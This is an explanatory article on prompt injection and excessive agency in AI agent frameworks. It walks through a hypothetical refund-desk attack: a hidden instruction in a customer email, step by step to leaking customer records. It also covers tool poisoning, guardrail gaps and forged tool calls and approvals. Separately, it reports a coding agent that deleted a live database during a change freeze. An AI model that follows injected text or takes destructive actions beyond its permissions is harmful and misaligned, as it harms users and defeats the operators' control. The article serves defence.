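# Prompt injection and excessive agency across agent orchestration frameworks

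## Agents, orchestration frameworks and the two risks

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next action and ordinary code carries it out. The action might be searching a database, sending an email or passing the job to another agent. Developers can write the code that carries out actions themselves, but many use an agent orchestration framework, a software library that runs the loop between a model, its tools, its saved state and other agents.

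This arrangement carries two security risks. In a prompt injection, an attacker gets malicious instructions into text that the model reads, and the model acts on them. Excessive agency means that an agent has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its task requires. Both rank high in the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of security risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an online community under a nonprofit foundation. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first and excessive agency third. Excessive agency was sixth in the 2025 edition. For the new edition, OWASP (2026) tested its experts' judgment against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, which backs the project, says the experts' judgment and the incident data match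 most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity sells protection for agents, so it has a commercial interest in that finding.

The choice of framework affects where an attacker's text can enter, how long it stays, which agents it reaches and what those agents can do, but no framework removes either risk.

### The agent loop at a refund desk

An online shop might run its refund desk with four agents. A triage agent reads customers' emails and works out what each one needs, a records agent queries customer data, a payments agent issues refunds, and a mail agent sends the replies. An email arrives about a broken kettle, with a few more sentences below the complaint in white text on a white background. They ask for a refund larger than the price of the order and for a copy of other customers' records to be sent to an outside address. A clerk who opened the email would see only the complaint, but the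 triage agent's model receives the text without the colours, so it reads the hidden sentences along with the rest.

The triage agent gets to that email by way of a loop:

1. The framework assembles the prompt. It joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each available tool, the messages so far and the newest input.
2. The model reads the prompt and emits either ordinary text or a tool call, a structured message that names a function and its arguments. Here the call would name the function that fetches an email, with the number of the message.
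3. The framework takes the tool call and executes the function. This step is known as dispatch.
4. The framework adds the result, in this case the full text of the kettle email, to the prompt, and the loop starts again.

The loop ends when the model stops calling tools. LangChain, the company behind two of the most common frameworks, describes the core of its agents the same way.

The model doesn't execute anything in this loop. It only outputs requests, and code at the third step can reject any of them. By the fourth step, though, the stranger's email is in the same prompt as the developer's instructions, and the model's next output depends on both.

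### What a framework adds to a model

A bare model interface takes text and returns text or a tool call. A developer still has to write the code that runs the called tool, stores the messages and determines what happens next.

A developer starts by registering tools. In LangChain, the developer gives an agent a model, a system prompt and a set of tools, and any Python callable can be a tool. This is convenient, but it also makes it easy to give the agent too much access. A function written for trusted code inside the company can become a tool that a model requests in response to an email.

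The framework also carries state (messages, variables and pending approvals) from one step to the next. Many frameworks can save a copy of the state, called a checkpoint, so that a run can resume after a crash. Routing determines which agent runs next, such as whether the records agent or the payments agent follows the triage agent after it reads an email. The developer can fix the path in advance or let a model choose. If a model chooses, text in the email may influence which agent it picks.

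Frameworks mostly leave authorization, the decision about who may do what, to the developer. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares four frameworks and cautions that an agent's name or session number does not prove its identity. It adds that a framework may support tool restrictions or approval steps without enforcing them automatically, so the protection depends on how the developer configures and connects them. *Agentic AI Frameworks* (Derouiche, Brahmi and Mazeni, 2025) surveys eleven frameworks and reaches a similar view, finding that most needed outside logic or manual setup before their safeguards enforced much.

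### The frameworks and their status

LangGraph and LangChain come from the same company. LangGraph is the lower layer, a runtime in which the developer defines the application as a graph. The nodes are steps, and state passes between them along the edges. LangChain is the quicker way to build a single agent. Its agents have run on LangGraph since version 1 of both, according to LangChain's *What's new in LangGraph v1*. A flaw in LangGraph's runtime can therefore also affect people who think of themselves as LangChain users. Developers can add code that runs before and after each step of the agent's loop, for instance to ask a person for approval.

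Microsoft has retired AutoGen, its framework for conversations among several agents. When Microsoft previewed AutoGen's successor in October 2025, it still promised bug fixes and security patches for AutoGen but no new features, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework*. According to a later notice in the README of Microsoft's *AutoGen*, the community now manages the project and new users should go elsewhere. A team that still runs AutoGen would do well to find out who will patch it.

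AutoGen's successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, merges it with Semantic Kernel, an older Microsoft library for business software. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 for Python and .NET on April 3, 2026, and committed to supporting it long term. Agents in the framework can work in sequence, in parallel, in a group chat or by handoff, where one agent transfers control to another. Lazer and colleagues tested AutoGen 0.7.5, so their results may not hold for Agent Framework.

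CrewAI organises agents as a team in which each agent has a role and a goal and can delegate work to the others. The OpenAI Agents SDK puts tool use, memory and instructions behind one high-level interface. Google ADK (Agent Development Kit) coordinates several agents that share memory. These descriptions follow Derouiche and colleagues and hold for mid-2025. Derouiche and colleagues also called Google ADK experimental, but that label is now more than a year old and needs checking against the current release.

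Strands Agents is an open-source library that Amazon Web Services released in May 2025. The developer supplies a model, a prompt and tools, and leaves most of the planning to the model. OpenClaw is closer to a finished product, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. Its gateway routes incoming messages to agents and persistent sessions. Lazer and colleagues tested version 2026.6.11, which lets the operator restrict each agent's tools and configure a sandbox, a closed environment for running commands.

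### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious instructions. In an indirect one, the attacker places them in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. The kettle email is an indirect injection because the shop is the user and the agent fetched the email with a tool. If the customer had typed the same sentences to the same model through a chat window on the shop's website, the injection would be direct.

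The two cases differ mainly in whose rights the attacker can abuse. Someone who types into the chat window has their own session, and a careful developer can limit the agent to what that customer may see and do. The sender of the email needs no account and, if the attack works, can use the rights that the shop gave to its agents.

Lazer and colleagues designed two experiments around this difference. The agent's task is to summarise a project report, but it also has a tool that reads a secret file. The task does not require this file, and the agent's safety instructions prohibit accessing it. The malicious instruction is in the user's request in one experiment and in the report in the other, where the request is harmless. Both experiments use the same four wordings: a plain order to ignore earlier instructions, a separator that appears to start a new task, a claim to speak for the developer,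 and an argument that a complete summary requires the secret file. The last wording contains nothing that looks like an attack on the system and reads like advice on doing the task well.

A model has no dependable way to tell such text from a real instruction because the whole prompt arrives as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate. Special markers show where the system prompt ends and where a tool result begins, but those markers are also tokens, and the model weighs them together with everything else when it computes what should come next. Ordinary software, by contrast, can keep commands and data apart. For example, a program that looks up a customer can send the database its query and the customer's name separately, and the database will never interpret the name as a command.

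Developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a tool result, which can make attacks fail more often. But this training only produces a tendency that no code enforces, so an attacker who can send a hundred emails needs only one to succeed.

Better training probably wouldn't fully solve the problem, because honest data is full of instructions too. For example, a refund desk exists to act on emailed requests like "Please send the money to my new card." Whether the agent should comply depends on who sent the email and what that person is entitled to, which even a better-trained model cannot determine from the wording alone.

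### Excessive agency and its three causes

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the risk as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model outputs, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Under this definition, the flaw is in the system around the model. A better model may trigger it less often, but fixing it requires changing the system.

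OWASP traces excessive agency to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy, often in combination. Functionality is excessive when a tool can do more than the task needs. A developer who wants an agent to read documents may pick a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them, or may forget to remove a plugin from an early trial. At the refund desk, the records agent has to look up an order, but if its tool accepts any database query, the agent can do much more.

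Permissions are what a tool's account is allowed to do in the system it connects to. OWASP gives the example of a tool that only needs to read data but connects to the database with an account that can also update, insert and delete it. Another example is a tool that should open one user's documents but logs in with an account that can open everyone's. The records agent has this problem if it can see every customer's records when each email concerns only one customer.

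Autonomy is excessive when high-impact actions go through without an independent check, as when the payments agent can pay out any sum and no person or program has to confirm it.

Excessive functionality and excessive permissions are easy to confuse, but developers fix them in different places. They remove an unneeded function by changing the tool, and an unneeded permission by changing the tool's account in the database or on the mail server. If a tool only looks up orders, the model can't use it to delete anything, even if the tool's account has permission to delete. However, a bug in the tool or a careless update could expose that permission. OWASP recommends that developers limit both functionality and permissions.

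### A way in, and what lies behind it

Injection gives an attacker influence over the model's function calls. The agent's functions, permissions and autonomy determine what the attacker can do with that influence. OWASP gives the example of a personal assistant that summarises incoming mail through a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP lists three remedies: a plugin that can only read, a login with read-only rights, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every draft. Any of them would interrupt the attack, although the model would still follow the malicious email's instructions. OWASP also mentions limiting the number of messages per hour, which would only reduce the damage.

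Either risk can occur alone. A program that summarises product reviews and has no tools can follow a hidden instruction and produce a false summary. This injection may mislead a reader, but the program cannot make payments or send or delete anything. Examples of excessive agency without an attacker are at least as easy to find, since OWASP counts model errors and badly written prompts among its triggers. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, without any prompt injection. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites the case as an example of a rogue agent, but the agent could not have deleted the database without the access rights to do so.

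Removing excessive agency does not remove all the risk, because an agent's powers are excessive only if they go beyond its task, and some tasks need dangerous powers. The mail agent must be able to send mail, and the payments agent must be able to pay. Even if a shop limited all four agents to exactly what a refund requires, a persuasive email might still win a refund that the customer does not deserve. The limits would keep that loss near the price of a kettle and protect the other customers' records, which are most of what the attacker wanted.

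Lazer and colleagues describe the same risks in terms of seven trust boundaries, which are points where data or requests pass between components that deserve different degrees of trust. Two lead into the model, one from the user, where direct injections enter, and one from outside content, where indirect injections enter. Three lead out to tools, the filesystem and the environment that executes commands, where a bad decision has real effects. The other two, to memory and to other agents, work in both directions. For example, a false record that the triage agent saves because of one attack may start another.

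### OWASP's categories for agents

OWASP's older list covers all applications that use a language model, including those that only produce text. In December 2025, OWASP added a list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with codes from ASI01 to ASI10. Members of Microsoft's AI Red Team helped review it, and Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* briefly describes each category. Eight of the ten closely concern how a framework runs tools, keeps state and connects agents.

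| Code | Category | What happens | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Injected instructions or poisoned content redirect the agent | The kettle email turns the triage agent from sorting mail to collecting records |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways or combinations | A customer lookup, then a mail to an outside address |
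| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | An attacker exploits delegated trust or inherited credentials | The payments agent pays because the triage agent asked |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Text that an agent writes or passes on runs as code | The records tool executes an expression from the email |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Corrupt stored context biases later decisions | A false refund rule from one email shapes next week's replies |
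| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Weak checks let an attacker forge or alter messages between agents | The payments agent accepts a forged request in the triage agent's name |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads across agents and tools | One misread email sets off a query, a payment and a reply |
| ASI09 | Human–agent trust exploitation | An attacker uses a person's trust in the agent to win approval | A tidy summary persuades a clerk to approve the inflated refund |

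The other two are ASI04 and ASI10. ASI04 covers tampered tools, plugins and other third-party components. ASI10 covers rogue agents, which drift or come under an attacker's control and then act beyond their intended scope.

The categories overlap a good deal. Lazer and colleagues classify their test of injected shell commands as both ASI02 and ASI05, and their test of a faked agent identity as both ASI07 and ASI10. The kettle email would count as ASI01 when the triage agent accepts the hidden request, as ASI02 when the records leave by mail, and perhaps as ASI03 when the payments agent pays. To stop the attack, a developer has to find where each of these steps happens in the code.

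## How tool calls are chosen, checked and run

A model outputs a tool call as text, and running that call can change a database, a payment system or someone's inbox. Several checks can stop the call before it takes effect, but few of them cover every kind of tool, and a framework may run some tools in a way that bypasses its own checks.

For simplicity, suppose the refund desk has one agent instead of four. Its four tools fetch an email, query customer data, issue a refund and send mail. The kettle email is in the inbox, with its hidden request for a larger refund and a copy of other customers' records.

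### What the model reads and what it picks

When a developer registers a function, the framework gives the model a name, a short description and a schema listing the function's arguments and their types. In LangChain's Python library, the description can come from the function's docstring. The model relies mostly on this information to decide whether a tool suits the task.

The sender of the kettle email can't edit those descriptions, because they are in the shop's code. But the email can give the model reasons to use a tool. If it claims that the shop has to compare each refund with similar orders, a broad customer query looks like a sensible next step. The email can also supply tool arguments, such as an amount or an address, and suggest a sequence of tool calls.

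Most agents choose one step at a time, a design known as ReAct (reason and act), so an email containing injected instructions can influence several steps. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) compares ReAct with plan-then-execute, where a model writes the whole plan before the agent reads any outside content. Under ReAct, each tool result can redirect the next call. With a fixed plan, injected text cannot add a call, but it can still corrupt the data passed between planned calls. In one of the paper's examples, an agent finds a company report online and emails a summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the web page can't make the agent call another tool, but can get phishing text into that email. The protection weakens if the agent rewrites its plan after reading a result, since the new plan then depends on outside text.

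Developers can shorten the list of tools before the model chooses one. In LangChain they use middleware, which is code that runs at set points in the agent's loop, and LangChain suggests filtering tools by the user's access rights. This removes a tool from the prompt but leaves its function registered. Developers who rely on such a rule should therefore apply it again at dispatch, where it would also stop calls that didn't come from a model.

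The model's provider can also determine which tool descriptions the model reads. LangChain says version 1.5.0 of LangChain for JavaScript includes middleware that sends the full tool catalogue to the provider, whose search then shows the model some of the tools on demand. This saves tokens but makes it harder to predict in a test which tools the model will see.

### What validation can catch

After the model picks a tool, the framework can check the arguments against the tool's schema. If a refund tool expects a number, validation rejects "forty pounds" but accepts 400 even when the correct refund is 40. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* says the framework also ignores arguments that the tool doesn't declare, so a malicious email can't disable a limit by getting the model to add an extra argument.

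Whether 400 is too much depends on the price of the kettle, which is in the order database and normally not in a schema. The refund function can look up the order and refuse anything above its price, and this check runs however the call arrived. For workflows in which one agent manages others, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* similarly advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

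### Code that refuses a call

The OpenAI Agents SDK has automatic checks called guardrails, whose names can be misleading. An input guardrail checks the user's initial message, and only for the first agent in a workflow. At the refund desk, that message might be "Handle the new emails", which is harmless. The kettle email arrives later as a tool result, so the input guardrail never checks it. An output guardrail checks the final answer, after the refund has already been paid.

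For this attack, the developer needs a tool guardrail, which is attached to one function and runs on every call to it. Before the call, the guardrail can let it proceed, skip it and send the model a message, or stop the whole run. After the call, it can replace the result. A guardrail after the email-fetching tool could screen the email before the model reads it, and one before the refund tool could reject the amount.

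Even where an input guardrail applies, tools may already have run when it triggers, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, because by default the guardrail runs in parallel with the model to save time. In the JavaScript version of March 2026, setting `runInParallel` to false makes the model wait for the guardrail to finish.

LangChain's `wrapToolCall` hook surrounds each tool call, so one piece of code can cover many tools. The developer's code in the hook can run the function once, several times or not at all. Hooks from several pieces of middleware nest, with the first in the list outermost. LangChain recommends putting critical middleware first, which is sensible for a check that must always run. But an inner hook could still rewrite arguments that the outer one had accepted, so a check on the final arguments has to sit inside any code that changes them.

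Microsoft Agent Framework also has middleware that can end a run early. Arcjet's *Agent framework security* lists the hooks in CrewAI and Google ADK to which the company attaches its own policy product, so it is a vendor's guide to finding those hooks, not an independent assessment.

| Framework | How an agent gets its tools | Where code can refuse a call | How a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
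| LangChain and LangGraph, 1.x releases (2026) | A list on the agent, which middleware can filter | `wrapToolCall`, around each call | A pause for the tools that the developer names |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (spring 2026) | A list on the agent, with name filters for outside servers | Tool guardrails on function tools | An approval setting on the tool or server |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (2026) | A list on the agent | Middleware | An approval setting on the tool |
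| CrewAI (2026) | A list on the agent or on one task | A hook before the tool call | Review of a task's answer, after its tools have run |
| Google ADK (2026) | A list on the agent | A callback on one agent, or a plugin for the whole run | A confirmation setting on function tools |

### Pausing for a person

An approval setting saves a tool call and holds it until someone responds. In LangChain, the developer lists the tools that need review in `interrupt_on`. Unlisted tools run immediately, so if a developer adds a tool and forgets to list it, its calls run without review and no error message appears.

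In LangChain, a reviewer can approve a tool call, edit its arguments, reject it or respond in the tool's place. Responding is meant for tools that ask the user a question. A clerk who responds "No, don't pay this" blocks the payment, but the model receives those words as a successful tool result. LangChain therefore tells developers to use a rejection to deny an action.

In Microsoft Agent Framework, the run ends when the model requests a tool that requires approval, and the response contains the pending call. The application has to get a decision and pass it back in a new run. Microsoft reminds developers to check for approval requests after every run until all of them have been resolved. *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework* notes that the decision can also come from a separate authorization system. Such a system is likely to apply a refund limit more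 consistently than a busy employee would.

Approving every tool call is tedious, so developers write rules to select the risky ones for review. These rules need care because they often test arguments that the model wrote. One sample in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* requires approval for an email if its subject contains the word "refund". This illustrates the setting, but injected text can get around the rule by suggesting another subject line. A LangChain sample allows file writes without review if the path begins with the workspace folder, but such a path can still lead outside that folder through parent-folder references (`..`). Another skips review for database queries that begin with SELECT, but in some databases such a query can call a function that changes data.

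LangChain runs the rule again when the agent resumes after a pause. If the result has changed from "review" to "no review", the tool runs and the framework ignores the clerk's decision, even a rejection. This could happen with a rule that depends on the time of day or on a running total that another process updates. The rule should therefore depend only on things that stay fixed during the pause. These conditional rules need LangChain 1.3.3 or later.

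By default, LangChain also puts all the calls from one model turn into a single request, and the reviewer's decisions must come back in the same order. An approval screen that sorts the calls by amount could therefore attach an approval to the wrong payment. From version 1.4.6, developers can choose to have LangChain pause separately for each call and use an identifier to match each decision to its call. LangChain recommends this option for new agents and plans to make it the default.

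In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a reviewer's decision normally covers one call, but the application can store it for every later call to the same tool in that run, whatever the arguments. A clerk who approves a £40 refund with that option also approves a £400 refund later in the run. The stored decision still applies if the application saves the run and resumes it later.

For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends giving a separate reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it, and refusing the call if the review times out. The refund desk could do the same, because if the clerk sees only the agent's explanation of why the payment is due, the kettle email may have shaped that explanation.

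### Calls that escape the checks

A check in the shop's code can only stop calls that code dispatches. Some tools run on the model provider's servers, where the provider executes the call and adds the result to the model's context. A web search of this kind can finish before the framework receives the response.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets an application connect to outside tools, such as a payment company's refund service, without custom code for each one. A program that offers such tools is called an MCP server. With a hosted connection in the OpenAI Agents SDK, OpenAI's API contacts the server, and OpenAI notes that the developer's Python process gets no further callback. With a local connection, the developer's own program makes the call and, according to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*, controls the connection, the approvals and the network boundaries.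 A team that needs to run calls through its own firewall or policy code has good reason to choose the local connection.

Handoffs also look like function calls to the model, but the SDK runs them by a separate path. According to OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese guide to guardrails, tool guardrails in May 2026 did not cover handoffs, hosted tools, agents that another agent calls as a tool, or the built-in tools for using a computer, running shell commands and applying patches. Leaving out shell commands is awkward because they can do more damage than most functions a developer would write. Arcjet, citing OpenAI's guide, reports that by September 2026 developers could attach tool guardrails to local MCP servers, but the guardrails still did not cover hosted MCP tools or handoffs.

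Approvals cover more types of tools than guardrails do in the same SDK. In the Python version of April 2026, they work for function tools, agents used as tools, local shell commands and patches, and local and hosted MCP servers. They do not work for shell environments that OpenAI hosts, so developers who move a shell from their own machine to OpenAI's lose the ability to require approval for its commands.

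Default approval settings differ even for the same hosted MCP tool. In the Responses API, OpenAI's interface for calling its models directly, each MCP call requires approval unless the developer turns this off, according to OpenAI. In the April 2026 JavaScript Agents SDK, calls run without approval by default, according to OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. A developer who moves working code from the API to the SDK may therefore lose the approval step without changing any setting, so it is safer to set the approval policy explicitly in both.

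An attack may also not need a tool call to send data out. If an application displays an image from an address in a tool result, the browser requests that address, which can contain private data. A guardrail on the mail tool would not run, because the agent never uses that tool. OpenAI warns against requesting or embedding such addresses unless the developer trusts the service behind them.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

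With an MCP server, an outsider can also write the tool descriptions, which the application fetches from the server and adds to the model's prompt. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed how a malicious server could abuse this, in an attack researchers call tool poisoning. Its demonstration used a tool described as adding two numbers, but the description also included instructions for the model to read private files and pass their contents as an extra argument.

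The kettle email can affect the agent only after the agent fetches it, but a poisoned tool description is in the prompt from the start and can work even if the agent never calls that tool. For example, the description might include an instruction to add a hidden recipient whenever the model sends mail with the shop's own mail tool. The malicious server would receive no call, and the log would show only a call to the legitimate tool with a strange argument.

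Servers still define their own tools and models still read the definitions, but there are now more warnings and controls. OpenAI now warns that a malicious server may include hidden instructions or change a tool's behaviour without notice, and recommends using servers run by the service's own provider, such as Stripe's server for Stripe payments. It has also built in safeguards that try to detect hidden instructions, but still tells developers to review inputs and outputs themselves.

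Developers can limit which tools they import from a server. OpenAI's *Guide to Using the Responses API's MCP Tool* suggests leaving out those that write data or have financial or security implications. But the filter matches tools by name, so if a server rewrites only the description of `search_orders`, the tool still passes.

Storing the tool list helps a little more. The Responses API does not fetch the list again while an earlier copy remains in the conversation, so the server cannot change the descriptions partway through. A new conversation fetches the server's current list. The Agents SDK may request the list from a local server at each run unless the developer turns on caching. OpenAI presents both mechanisms as ways to save time, and neither involves anyone reading the descriptions. For security, a team would have to review each description and schema, record a fingerprint of the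 approved text, and refuse the tool if the fingerprint changes. Even then, the server could change what the tool does without changing its description.

Loading tools on demand is meant to save tokens, but it may also reduce exposure to poisoned tool definitions. With deferred loading in the Responses API, the model first gets only the server's label and a general description, both of which the developer can write. It gets the individual tool definitions when it searches for them. A poisoned definition on a rarely used server would then stay out of most prompts, but it would still work in any conversation that needed that server.

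### Agents that write and run code

A structured function call limits the model to a list of tools and their arguments. Some agents write a program instead. smolagents, a library from Hugging Face, has an agent type that writes its actions as Python code. AutoGen has code executors, which run the code in an agent's messages. Writing code is useful for tasks such as data analysis, where one short program can replace a dozen separate calls.

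Letting the model write programs also changes what an attacker can ask for. Suppose the shop's query tool returns one order at a time. Copying 5,000 records through function calls takes 5,000 calls, and a hook can count them and stop the agent at ten. A program can copy them all in one loop, which counts as a single action if the framework checks only the program as a whole. If the interpreter has network access, the program can also send the records out without the mail tool. The agent can now do whatever the interpreter, its libraries and its account permit, not only what the registered tools allow.

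Inspecting code before it runs is a weak defence because the same effect can be coded in countless ways, so the protection has to come from the sandbox. smolagents can run code in a restricted interpreter inside the application's process or, for stronger isolation, in a container or remote environment. AutoGen can run code on the local machine or in a Docker container, and Del Rosario and colleagues single out the Docker option as a security feature. But a container protects little if the developer mounts the customer database inside it, passes in the payment password or leaves outgoing network access open.

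Developers can add a checkpoint where model-written code acts outside its sandbox. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* (August 2026 version) describes approval of a connector call before the code invokes the tool. The code can sort and calculate freely inside the sandbox, but actions outside it go through a connector that can wait for a person's approval. This gives developers back some of the control that function calls offer, provided the code has no other way out of the sandbox.

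The line between function calls and code execution isn't always sharp. A tool that accepts any database query or shell command is formally a function call, but its one argument is a program. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTKERNEL* that hooks in a framework can inspect a tool's parameters but do not control what the operating system then does. A command may start a second process that can do things the hook never checked. The paper promotes their own security layer for agents, which monitors such processes, but the limitation follows from the hooks' position in the framework. A developer should treat a shell tool as code execution, whatever the framework calls it.

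### Permission for each tool and for a sequence

None of the refund desk's four tools is suspicious by itself, but a developer who approves each one separately has not approved the sequences in which they can be called. Four tools allow 256 different sequences of four calls, even before counting different arguments.

A check on a single tool call usually receives the tool's name and arguments. If the mail tool is about to send a list of names and addresses to an outside company, the list could be today's deliveries for the courier or a copy of stolen records, and the arguments might look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the check also needs the source of the text and a record of the agent's earlier actions.

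Frameworks provide places to keep that history. LangChain's middleware can store flags and counters in the agent's state, and an approval rule in the OpenAI Agents SDK receives the run's context along with the arguments. The shop could set a flag when the agent reads customer data and then require approval for outgoing mail. This is more reliable than searching the mail for secrets. OpenAI's sample tool guardrail rejects text that contains the opening characters of an API key, but a model could get past it by encoding the key or splitting it in two. With the flag, however, almost every reply would wait for a clerk, because the refund desk reads customer data for nearly every email.

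With all four tools on one agent and only ordinary checks in place, the kettle email could proceed like this:

1. A scheduled job tells the agent to handle new emails. The input guardrail finds nothing wrong with that request.
2. The agent fetches the kettle email. The hidden sentences are now in the same prompt as the descriptions of all four tools.
3. The model calls the customer query with a broad filter. The arguments fit the schema, and the developer has marked reading as safe, so the framework runs it at once.
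4. The model requests a refund above the price of the kettle. This call needs approval, and a clerk may notice the amount.
5. The model sends the records to the outside address under the subject "Your kettle". Mail needs approval only if the subject mentions a refund, so this one goes out.
6. The agent reports that it has answered the customer. The output guardrail runs on that sentence and finds no problem.

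The clerk may have saved the shop some money at the fourth step, but the customers' records are gone, even though no call in the list used a forbidden tool.

An honest refund uses the same tools in the same order as the attack. The agent reads the email, looks up the order, pays and replies. Plan-then-execute would help less here than in many other tasks, because a normal plan already contains every tool the attacker wants. It could prevent a second, unplanned email, but the attacker could have the records put into the planned one. The attack differs from an honest refund in the tool arguments, which specify the records, the amount of money and the recipient.

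The shop can take most of these choices away from the model. The query tool can accept an order number and return that order only if it belongs to the sender. The refund tool can calculate the maximum refund from the order, and the mail tool can reply only to the address on the order. The model would still write the reply, and the hidden sentences might still influence its wording, but the agent would have no other customer's records to include.

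## Forged tool calls and forged approvals

The kettle email works only if a model reads it and requests the wrong tool calls. Some frameworks have also run tool calls that no model requested. At Black Hat USA in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of the company Stealth, presented flaws of this kind in products from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel. They call the pattern CoreBreak. In each case, according to The Hacker News (2026), the software treated data shaped like a tool call as sufficient authority to run the tool.

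### Running a tool without the model

The framework normally dispatches a tool call a moment after the model emits it. If someone else can write data in the same format to the place where the framework reads its next call, the framework must distinguish forged calls from real ones. The vulnerable products lacked provenance, a verifiable record of where each call came from.

A forged call runs without the model, so the system prompt, safety training, and filters on the model's input and output can't stop it. Tests of whether the model refuses dangerous requests won't find the flaw. A limit inside the refund function would still work. The attacker can only call tools that the developer has connected, so excessive agency increases the possible damage here too.

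The table gives each flaw's number in the public CVE catalogue and its severity score out of 10. The advisories don't address whether anyone exploited the flaws before the fixes. Ingber and Ivgi say they sent working demonstrations to the vendors and have not published them.

| Product | CVE and severity | What the attacker needs | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness | CVE-2026-18830, 8.6 | A valid login to the service | AWS changed the service by July 31, 2026 |
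| Google ADK for Python, tool confirmations | CVE-2026-18236, 9.3 | A way to add or alter events in a session's history | Version 2.5.0, July 16, 2026 |
| Google ADK for Python, resumable mode | No separate CVE | A way to submit a user message that contains a function call | Version 2.5.0, July 16, 2026 |
| Vercel `@ai-sdk/harness-codex` | CVE-2026-64650, 6.3 | Code running in the agent's Linux sandbox during a session with host tools | Version 1.0.29, July 10, 2026 |
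| Vercel `@ai-sdk/harness-opencode` | CVE-2026-64651, 6.3 | The same as for `harness-codex` | Version 1.0.28, July 10, 2026 |

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore's harness is a managed service that runs the agent loop on AWS's servers. An application sends it a list of messages through the InvokeHarness interface, and the last message is normally the user's text. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), if the last message contained a tool call instead, the loop could run the named tool directly.

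Suppose the shop hosted its refund agent there and gave a delivery company a login to ask about returns. The company was allowed to talk to the agent, but the flaw would also have let it specify the refund tool and the amount.

Before a request reaches the loop, AWS now rejects any tool call in its last message, and customers don't have to install anything. The call's position matters because some legitimate requests also contain tool calls. *CoreBreak*, trackr.live's analysis of the flaws, explains that some tools run on the caller's side, and the caller then sends back the model's tool call followed by its result. Rejecting every tool call in a request would break those tools.

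### The same shortcut in Strands

According to the researchers, AWS built the harness on its open-source library, Strands Agents. If the latest message contains a tool call, the Python version of Strands skips the model and runs the tool. The Hacker News found this shortcut still in the main branch on August 5, 2026. A change proposed in April would have removed it, but the proposal was closed on June 19 without being merged.

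An application is exposed only if an outsider can supply structured messages or alter the stored history. For example, a web endpoint may read a field called "prompt" from a request and pass it to the agent without checking that it is plain text. A caller can then send a list of message blocks in that field, including a tool call. trackr.live recommends accepting only non-empty strings in the field.

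AWS has published no CVE or patch for applications that use Strands directly, but it has documented the behaviour. As of July 30, 2026, Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* advises developers to build the history from their own application, not from input that a caller can shape. If a Python application has to accept outside history, the developer should strip tool calls from the end until the last message contains none, because removing one message can expose another tool call.

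Even this does not prevent forged tool results. A caller could insert a false result recording that the customer has returned the kettle. That message alone would not trigger a tool, but the model would read it and might then request the refund itself.

### Why a pause creates the opening

The shortcut in Strands has a legitimate use in resuming interrupted runs. Any framework that waits for human approval needs something similar, because the clerk may take an hour to answer, and by then the program that ran the model may have stopped. The framework therefore has to save the pending call, read it back later and run it.

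It also has good reason not to ask the model again, since a second turn might produce a different call from the one the clerk approved. So every approval system of this kind has a path from saved data to a running tool, with no model in between. An attacker who can change the saved call or forge the clerk's answer can use the pause that was meant to protect the shop to run a call the clerk didn't approve.

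Some designs send the pending tool call to the user's browser and store nothing on the server. TanStack, which makes a JavaScript library for AI applications, advertises that its approval flow needs no database because the browser returns the message history along with the decision. The server then has to treat its own earlier messages as outside input.

### Google ADK's forged confirmations

Google ADK added its confirmation feature in version 1.14.0 in September 2025, according to NewReleases' *github google/adk-python v1.14.0* (2025). ADK records a session as a series of events, which include user messages, function calls and tool results. When a tool requires confirmation, ADK issues a request with an identifier and waits for an answer. According to the documentation of ZenML, a company whose software works with ADK, the answer arrives as a message in the user's role, and ADK uses the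 identifier to match it to the request.

Matching the identifier was not enough. *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, reports that ADK did not verify that the tool belonged to the agent about to run it, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the arguments matched the original call.

At the refund desk, the model might request a £40 refund and the clerk might see that amount on the screen. Before version 2.5.0, an attacker who could inject events into the session could forge a confirmation for £400, and ADK would pay it. The attacker could also confirm a call the model had never made. Version 2.5.0 added all three checks, but an approval record from an earlier version doesn't prove by itself that the clerk saw the call that ran.

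The score of 9.3 is for an attack that requires no account. Whether an application requires one depends on how its developer exposed the session history, so some deployments were at much lower risk than the score suggests.

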